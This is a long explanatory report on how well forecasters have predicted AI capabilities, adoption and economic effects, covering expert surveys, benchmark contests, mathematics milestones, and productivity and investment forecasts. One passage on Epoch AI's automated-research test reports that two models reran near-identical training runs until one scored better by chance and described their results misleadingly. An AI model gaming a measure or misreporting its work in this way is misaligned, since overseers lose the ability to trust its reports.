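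In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences. Their main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. A second survey in 2022 put that date at about 2060. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and a third survey in 2023, with almost 3,000 respondents, put the date at 2047 (also reported in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*).

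Nobody can check the accuracy of those dates yet, and they depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116.

The surveys also asked about narrower milestones, some of which can be scored. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a high-school essay that would earn good marks by 2026, and ChatGPT could do it in 2022. They expected a machine to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an exam for North American mathematics students, in about 2050. In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best human score was 90. But the researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and none could. They underestimated AI most in mathematics, where they had assumed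 that a task only a few clever people can do must be hard for a machine.

### Forecasts of test scores

A standard test makes forecasts much easier to score because everyone agrees in advance on the questions and the marking. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests at the end of June in each of the next four years. The tests included MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level. Steinhardt describes the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results of a survey about 2025 answered by a larger group of 421 people.

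| Test | For | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Recognising actions in video | June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising deliberately altered images | June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts set the score of 1) | End of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
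| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |

The MATH forecast for 2022 was the worst, although the forecasters had both skill and incentives. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50% by 2026. Steinhardt had thought the contest's forecasts for MATH were too aggressive.

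However, the size of the error was partly luck. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. Progress on a test can come in a few large jumps, so a forecast's error on a fixed date is a noisy measure of how well the forecaster understood the trend. The contest forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU again in 2023, which is harder to attribute to timing.

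The forecasts for 2025 were much better. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Forecasters may have learned from the earlier surprises, but the respondents were also different people. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were unusually ready to believe in fast progress. They still forecast only about half the actual combined revenue of three leading AI companies.

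### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were specialists in those subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. Four of these questions were about AI tests, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025.

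| Outcome | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models raised all four scores, so the outcomes were far from independent and are better read as one big surprise to both groups than as four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' combined probability for all of them would have been 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, and the specialists' would have been about 1 in 500.

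People who worried about rapid AI progress didn't forecast the Olympiad result much better. In a public exchange before the tournament, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance of an AI winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected faster and more sudden progress, gave at least 16%.

In the same tournament, both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the two groups had forecast $3.50 and $4.50.

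### Mathematics in 2026

In August and September 2025, experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), part of a long-running survey, estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave 60% by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), and 20% by 2030, according to Aigazine. Spread evenly over the years, that is a chance of about 4% a year.

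Within a year, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026).

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture bearing on how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous of the remaining problems. On 12 August *Scientific American* published Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, about a partial advance on a related question. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis itself. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every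 step, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

Almost nobody had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 just days earlier, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The Metaculus date probably exaggerates the error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many users don't update their forecasts, though he doubts that a fresh estimate would have been close to 2026.

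The direction of forecast errors has changed since 1957, most clearly in mathematics. The errors below use Mullins's measure, the year an event happened minus the year forecast.

| Forecast | Expected | Happened | Error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest | +29 |
| AI researchers, 2016: AI matches the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2025 | −25 |
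| Superforecasters, 2022: IMO gold | 2035 | 2025 | −10 |
| Specialists, 2022: IMO gold | 2030 | 2025 | −5 |
| Tao, October 2026: Riemann hypothesis | 2050 | 2026 | −24 |
| Metaculus, November 2026: Riemann hypothesis | 2035 | 2026 | −9 |

Using 1996 as the first outcome date is lenient to Simon and Newell. That year, a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years, but people had chosen the problem.

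These results do not fit well with the claim that forecasters underestimate subtle technologies and overestimate dramatic ones. If that were so, forecasters should have expected a gold medal and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis too soon, because both are visible events that anyone can picture, but they expected them too late. The improvements behind these events were mostly gradual, and gradual improvement can produce a sudden event when a system passes a threshold.

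Whether a forecast comes true also depends on how strictly the question defines success. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The question requires the AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude towards the approach it used, so his proof might never meet these requirements.

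### Where AI fell short

Some recent forecasts have been too optimistic. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than the smartest human by 2025, or within two years. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September 2025 AI was writing far less than 90% of code across the software industry, though it now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

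If AI could do the work of AI researchers, it might speed up its own development, so several groups have tested how close it is. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test by the research group Epoch AI. The group chose a recent training method that people had invented, then asked two models that had never seen it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent something as good. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

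Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. Sol achieved 35% of its gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much Sol's technique slowed training. Sol apparently got this gain by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both described their results misleadingly. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still didn't match it. These results come from a single task, and Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

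AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found a similar gap in two case studies. Agents do well on research tasks whose results are easy to check but fall short on open-ended ones. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that in October the leading models met about 65% of the marking criteria on Epoch's everyday work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

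The researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show the same unevenness. In January Cotra chose five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of 13 August:

- AI had clearly finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem in that year's IMO, both from the easier group.
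- It had probably made a simple visual novel, and it had proved results worthy of a top mathematics journal, though perhaps without being able to write the paper.
- It was close to making a coherent four-minute video.
- Nobody had documented an AI system organising a child's birthday party, and organising a wedding for 100 guests was far out of reach.

Cotra gave five of the tasks an 80% chance of being done by the end of December and the other five a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, about five of the ten should be done by then. Two to four were done by mid-August. Cotra thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected, but the count is close to what a well-calibrated forecaster would see. The tasks also had to be easy to specify, and Cotra warned that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

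### The AI effect

People often stop calling a task AI once a machine can do it, a tendency known as the *AI effect*. The historian Pamela McCorduck described how, each time someone got a computer to do something new, critics replied that it wasn't really thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet." Software that reads handwritten addresses, plans routes or filters spam came at least partly from AI research, but few of its users think of it as AI.

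Progress in AI can be hard to see if people stop calling a task AI once machines have been doing it for a while. Suppose machines master four new tasks every year, and people call each one AI for two years. After ten years machines can do 40 tasks, and people call eight of them AI. After twenty years machines can do 80, and people still call eight of them AI. Someone who judges the field by what people call AI will see no progress in the second decade, even though the number of tasks machines can do doubled.

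But people sometimes have good reason to change their minds about how much intelligence a task requires. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Anyone who had agreed with Hofstadter was right to conclude that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought, but would have been wrong to conclude that AI had not advanced.

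The same argument has started about the Riemann hypothesis. In 2024 the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that if an AI proved it, mathematicians' jobs would be the least of our problems. After the proof, some people suggested that the problem must have been easier than everyone believed. According to Häggström, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares accepted this, but replied that better ways of building AI might then also be easier to find than people expect. Williams, by contrast, raises the possibility that skill at the hardest mathematics does not carry over to planning a wedding.

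### Who forecast best, and how

An early tournament on AI progress ran on Metaculus from December 2018 to December 2019. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), the community's forecasts had an average *Brier score* of 0.146 on the questions that had resolved. This score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who assigned 62% to every outcome that occurred would score about 0.146, so the community's forecasts were only moderately informative.

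In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt ranked several groups' forecasts for 2023. He placed Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the AI specialists in the persuasion tournament, its superforecasters and finally the contest forecasters on the site Hypermind. He based the ranking on two tests, and because the tournament had no questions about 2023, he had to judge its participants partly by later Metaculus forecasts. Still, the specialists were also ahead of the superforecasters on AI in the tournament's results in 2025, though the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions.

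Steinhardt listed the ways a score could rise, such as larger models, more training on mathematics and better prompts, and estimated how much each would add. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. He had also noticed that Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU, 72.5%, was lower than the 74.2% achievable by combining two existing models.

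Simple trend lines also did well in the tournament. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Combining their forecasts made them much more accurate, but still no better than the trend rule. These results cover every subject, though, and many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Assuming no change would have predicted scores on the MATH benchmark very badly.

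The research organisation METR provides a better test for AI. It estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and roughly every four months more recently. The best model then managed tasks of about an hour. Nine months after that model's release, the slower trend gives 2.4 hours and the faster one 4.8. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was 4 hours 49 minutes, although the uncertainty ran from under 2 hours to more than 20. Betting on a recent burst of growth had ruined the companies that believed UUNET, but here it gave the closer forecast. By early March 2026 progress had already made Cotra's forecast for this measure look too conservative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving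 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, reports that the measurement itself is becoming a problem.

Trend lines need a series of measurements, which existed for software tasks but not for proofs of famous conjectures. Forecasters had to use judgement on the Riemann hypothesis, and Tao's deep knowledge of number theory didn't help him predict how quickly AI would improve. In the survey about 2025, respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 predicted test scores about as well as those who expected it later, which gives little reason to trust forecasters for having the right general outlook.

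No study has yet compared these methods on a large number of AI questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

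## How fast AI has spread since 2022, compared with forecasts

Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but American businesses predicted their own use of it fairly well six months ahead. Forecasts of AI's effect on profits, jobs and productivity are harder to judge because the measured effects are still small and researchers disagree about them. Most figures since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 concern *generative AI*, which produces text, images or other content on request.

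### How many people and firms use AI

In September 2023, the US Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Economic Innovation Group reports that, by this measure, use rose from 4.6% of firms at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. That November, the Bureau widened the question to "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to 17.3%. By December 2026 it was 25.0%, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

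Anyone who joins the two series will conclude that use grew more than fivefold in three years. But about seven percentage points of the rise came from the new wording. If use grew at the same rate under both definitions, the real increase was about threefold:

(10 / 4.6) × (25.0 / 17.3) ≈ 3.1

The Census Bureau's first question missed many uses of AI. In the European Union, only about 21% of firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it for marketing and sales. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) applies the European pattern to the United States and estimates that 34% of American firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025. That is twice the share the Census Bureau found even after it changed its question. The Bureau asks one general question, whereas European officials show firms a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition, which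 might remind a manager of the firm's dictation software.

Figures also differ because some count firms and others count workers. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney and colleagues (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. TechInformed notes that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but only 26.6% of employment. If 17% of those small firms and 37% of the larger ones used AI, then 18% of all firms would use it, and they would employ about 32% of workers.

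A survey of senior business leaders produced a much higher estimate, 78% when weighted by employment. TechInformed suggests that the concentration of workers in large firms helps explain the gap, but weighting can't explain all of it. If 18% of firms used AI, including every firm with 50 or more employees, they would employ only about 77% of workers. The business leaders must have counted more things as using AI, or come from firms that were unusually likely to use it.

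Workers have also been surveyed. The employee figures below come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. The last two rows come from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, where the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming update their survey results.

| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
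|---|---|---|
| US businesses, December 2026 | AI in any business function | 25.0% |
| US employees, August 2026 | AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| US employees, August 2026 | AI at work at least a few times a week | 32% |
| US employees, August 2026 | AI at work every day | 16% |
| Employed adults aged 18–64, second quarter of 2026 | Generative AI for their job | 45.2% |
| All adults aged 18–64, second quarter of 2026 | Generative AI for any purpose | 61.8% |

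AI use can look universal or marginal, depending on whether a writer quotes 62% or 16%. Daily use has grown faster than occasional use, though from a much lower level. eWeek's *Daily AI Use at Work Has Doubled* (2025) gives Gallup's earlier figures as 8% for daily use and 40% for use at least a few times a year. Since then, daily use has doubled and the broader measure has grown by about a third. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that Hartley and colleagues found a recent fall in use at work, while Gallup and Bick's team found continued growth.

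Worldwide counts are much rougher. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm, reported in June that more than a billion people use AI tools each month, and that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February by OpenAI's count. It also quoted an estimate that generative AI has reached 53% of the world's population. That would be more than four billion people, so the estimate can't be measuring the same thing as the monthly figure. Adding up the users of each chatbot would count many people more than once, since many use several.

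All these surveys may miss AI that people use without noticing. The Stanford lab warns that people may not report spell checking, autocomplete and other features built into familiar software. In their 2024 surveys, Bick's team first asked whether people had heard of generative AI. About a quarter said no and skipped the rest, so they counted as non-users even if their email program was drafting their replies. The Census Bureau's new question handles this better because its guidance tells firms to include AI built into other software, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, though a manager still has to know that it is there.

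### Businesses' forecasts of their own use

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months. Their answers form a long series of adoption forecasts that anyone can check for accuracy. Using them avoids the bias of looking only at famous mistakes.

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares businesses' forecasts of AI use with actual use. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then briefly faster, and then close to expectations. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. It also reports that in the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

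*Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, found that firms' forecasts were within two percentage points of actual use on average. That is a large error when only 5% of firms use AI, but a small one when 20% do. The latest forecast was too low, since firms predicted that about 22.7% would be using AI in December 2026 and actual use was 2.3 points higher. If use was about 21% when they made that forecast six months earlier, they expected less than half of the growth that followed. They now expect use to reach 28.2% within six months.

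Managers know their own budgets and plans, so they should forecast well over six months, but longer forecasts will be harder. Between May and July 2026, researchers asked senior executives in seven countries what they expected over the next three years. In most of those countries, executives forecast a fall in the share of firms using generative AI, with American, British and German firms expecting the largest falls. The Stanford lab that reports these results says the executives also expected more use of every other kind of AI, including robots and machine learning for data processing. The Census Bureau counts all of these together, so its figure could keep rising even if the executives are right.

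### Personal computers, the internet and the cloud

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming compared AI with earlier technologies by counting years from the first mass-market product. They counted from the IBM PC in August 1981 for personal computers, from the opening to commercial traffic in April 1995 for the internet, and from ChatGPT for generative AI. They modelled their questions on those the Census Bureau had asked about computers since 1984.

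The table uses their revised figures for AI. The last column shows how long the odds of use (users divided by non-users) took to double, assuming a ceiling of 100%.

| Technology | Earlier share | Later share | Doubling time of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 45% after nearly 2 years | 62% after 3.5 years | 1.7 years |
| Internet | 20% after 2 years | 60% after 7 years | 1.9 years |
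| Personal computers | 20% after 3 years | 70% after 22 years | 5.9 years |

AI has spread much faster than personal computers did. Since 2024, the odds of using AI have doubled at almost the same rate as the odds of using the internet did, but AI use was already at 45%, compared with 20% for the internet at the same age. That higher starting level puts AI a little over three years ahead of the internet.

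Much of that head start came from the internet. Early computer buyers had to pay for expensive hardware, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free to anyone with a browser, and by 2022 about 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a home with internet access. The complements already existed, to use Rosenberg's term for how optical fibre relates to lasers. Because AI is cheap, people may also adopt it while getting little from it, which was less likely for someone who had just paid for a computer.

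The starting dates are also debatable. Three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from that year would make the spread of computers look even slower. The internet already had millions of users before its chosen starting date. Bick's team chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT when each technology had its first mass-market product.

AI's lead over computers is smaller at work than outside it. In the original results, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs after two years, compared with 25% who used computers after three. Outside work, the figures were 34% for AI and 5% for computers. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) uses revised figures, which put AI ahead at work as well. But it also estimates that people were using AI during only 1% to 7% of working hours in late 2024. The adoption figures count everyone who uses the technology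 equally, whether a secretary who used a word processor all day in 1984 or an accountant who asks a chatbot one question a month.

Cloud computing is harder to compare because no equivalent survey followed it from the start. Many people who stored photographs or read email online did not know they were using it. Bick's team quotes Aaron Levie, who founded the online storage company Box, on how the cloud entered offices in the early 2010s. Employees signed up through a web browser and used the service at work, often for a year or more before the technology department was involved. Levie sees the same pattern with AI, which would help explain why workers report more use than their employers do.

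Measured roughly by revenue, OpenAI has grown faster than Amazon's cloud business did. Amazon's took in $7.9 billion in 2015, nine years after its launch, and OpenAI passed $10 billion in 2025, three years after ChatGPT. Revenue doesn't measure profit, however, and OpenAI could rent existing data centres, while Amazon had to create a business to fill its own.

### Forecasts of profits, jobs and productivity

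Economists who forecast AI's effect on productivity have differed by more than a factor of ten. The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which starts from a simple formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and assumed that using it would be profitable for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14.4%, the productivity gain over the decade is about 0.7%. If AI became profitable for all the tasks it could affect, the same formula would give 2.9%. The result therefore depends mainly on how many tasks AI will do well and cheaply enough to be profitable. That is partly a forecast of AI's capabilities, and Acemoglu's inputs came from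 studies of early chatbots.

At the optimistic end, the Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani forecast in 2023 that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years, which compounds to about 16%. Their forecast isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's, which measures output relative to all inputs rather than to labour alone. Goldman's ten years also begin only after AI is in wide use. Even so, the two forecasts are too far apart for both to be right.

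Bick's team estimated the potential gain from actual use by asking workers how much longer the previous week's work would have taken without AI. Users reported saving an average of 5.4% of their hours, which is 1.4% of hours across all workers. The team used a standard economic model to convert that into a potential productivity gain of 1.1%. This already exceeds Acemoglu's figure for the decade, but it depends on people judging their time savings correctly and using the time to produce more.

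So far companies report few large gains. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had stopped growing. In one survey, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

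Gallup found that 65% of employees in organisations that have introduced AI think it has helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate. More than half of the AI-using firms that Bonney and colleagues studied used it in three or fewer business functions. These firms resemble the factory owners who installed an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts.

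The evidence on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found in August 2026 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find widespread displacement. Faisal (2026) also covers the 19% gap in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*. But Highfill and Samuels, in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, found that AI was associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers. They studied whole industries, where young workers' job gains in one occupation can offset losses in another, and their results were weaker when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

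Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count leaves out vacancies that firms never filled, and some firms may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Goldman also estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres have risen 319,000 above trend since 2022. Data centre construction may so far have created more jobs than companies say they have cut because of AI, though the construction work ends when the buildings are finished.

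### Investment as a forecast

Companies build data centres to meet the demand they expect, so their spending is an implicit forecast. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion that year. Those four and Oracle spent $412 billion in 2025, or about 1.3% of American GDP, according to TechInformed. Lichtenberg puts AI-related investment by companies worldwide at more than $1 trillion for 2026.

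A simple calculation shows roughly what such spending assumes. If equipment lasts *n* years and investors want an annual return of *r*, the equipment has to earn this much each year, after electricity, wages and other running costs:

annual earnings needed = spending × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Equipment that costs $1 trillion and lasts five years must generate about $264 billion a year to recover its cost and return 10%. If companies spent $1 trillion every year, they would have five years' worth of equipment in use at once and would need about $1.3 trillion a year. That is well above Gartner's $723 billion forecast for all public cloud spending in 2025, even before subtracting the providers' costs. The real requirement is lower, because buildings last much longer than chips and some of the return will come from better advertising or cheaper operations rather than from selling AI. But the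 spending makes sense only if AI's economic effect soon becomes much larger than the 37% of companies in McKinsey's survey suggest.

In the autumn of 2026 investors became less confident. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. Only some of those worries concern demand for AI. The Nasdaq fell much further in the dot-com crash, by 78%, and internet use kept growing throughout.

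### Is this Amara's law?

If Amara's law holds for AI, investors and economists expect too much of the next few years and too little of the decades after. Some evidence seems to fit the first half of that pattern. In October 2026, Goldman forecast that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*), or roughly 15 million people in the United States. A month later, Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* reported that Goldman considered the layoffs delayed, because companies tend to save such cuts for a recession.

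Goldman may be right, but until layoffs come, no one can tell whether they are delayed or the forecast was wrong. The J-curve creates the same difficulty for productivity forecasts.

Forecasts of AI use fit Amara's law badly. Businesses expected too much growth in 2023, as the law predicts, but too little in the second half of 2026. By Ridley's rough timetable, expectations should stay too high until about 2032, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022. If the count starts at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 instead, the long run arrived decades ago.

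Forecasts with numbers and dates will be easier to check. Among American businesses, 28.2% expect to be using AI by about June 2027, and the Census Bureau can test that forecast with its next few surveys if it doesn't change the question again. The executives' forecasts of productivity and employment run to around 2029, and Acemoglu's 0.7% forecast runs to 2034. To check these, economists will have to separate AI's contribution from everything else that changes productivity, and they still disagree about how much computers contributed in the 1990s.

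## What the record implies for forecasting general AI

The history of the internet, cloud computing and solar power suggests an argument about general AI:

1. Forecasters underestimate subtle technologies.
2. General AI is arriving as a subtle technology.
3. Present forecasts of general AI are therefore probably too low, meaning that their dates are too late or their effects too small.

Forecasters can predict too little growth for a technology that is already spreading and getting cheaper, as the IEA did with solar power. AI meets both conditions, since more people use it every year and the price of a given level of performance has dropped steeply. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that forecasters underestimate gradually spreading technologies in general. Scored forecasts don't show such a pattern, and a selection effect may explain many of the best-known examples.

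General AI is also an odd example of a subtle technology. Thinking machines have been common in fiction since at least Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", and companies now publicise every new model. Forecasters are therefore unlikely to overlook general AI the way the postcard artists overlooked the internet. But AI has improved through steady gains in software. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), describes this progress in mathematics. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve school competition problems in 2024. The Olympiad gold medal and the Navier–Stokes solution followed in the next two years, but none of these steps marked the arrival of general AI.

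This mixture makes it hard to predict which way forecasts will be wrong. Availability would make people expect general AI too soon, because they have seen it in films, while exponential growth bias would make them expect it too late.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion couldn't hold for every current forecast, because the forecasts differ by more than twenty years. If general AI arrived in 2035, forecasts of 2050 would have been too late and forecasts of 2027 too early.

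### Evidence from recent AI forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI are a better guide than comparisons with the internet. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the industry's hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's forecasts against the following 18 months. Nearly all of them, including his, underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. But any cautious forecaster will look bad after 18 months of fast progress, and most of the outcomes depended on a few models.

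Nobody should be able to predict which way a good forecaster's next revision will go, because someone who expects, on average, to say 60% next year should say 60% now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the earlier forecasts were biased. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports an upward revision. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though a single upward revision could reflect surprising news rather than bias.

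One of the panel's capability forecasts already looks too low. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. On 8 May 2026, while the survey was still open, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of 3 hours 6 minutes at that success rate. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings away, which would take until early 2027 at METR's slower long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, or until late 2026 at one every four months. Progress would have to slow sharply for AI to take until 2030.

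Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, drew a more modest conclusion. He commissioned Leech's study of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein partly to answer the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future. The three writers had mostly guessed, with little evidence and no probabilities, yet between a third and a half of their long-range predictions came true. Karnofsky pointed out that modern AI forecasts draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours. He argued that even if those forecasts turned out no better than Heinlein's, people should take seriously the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history.

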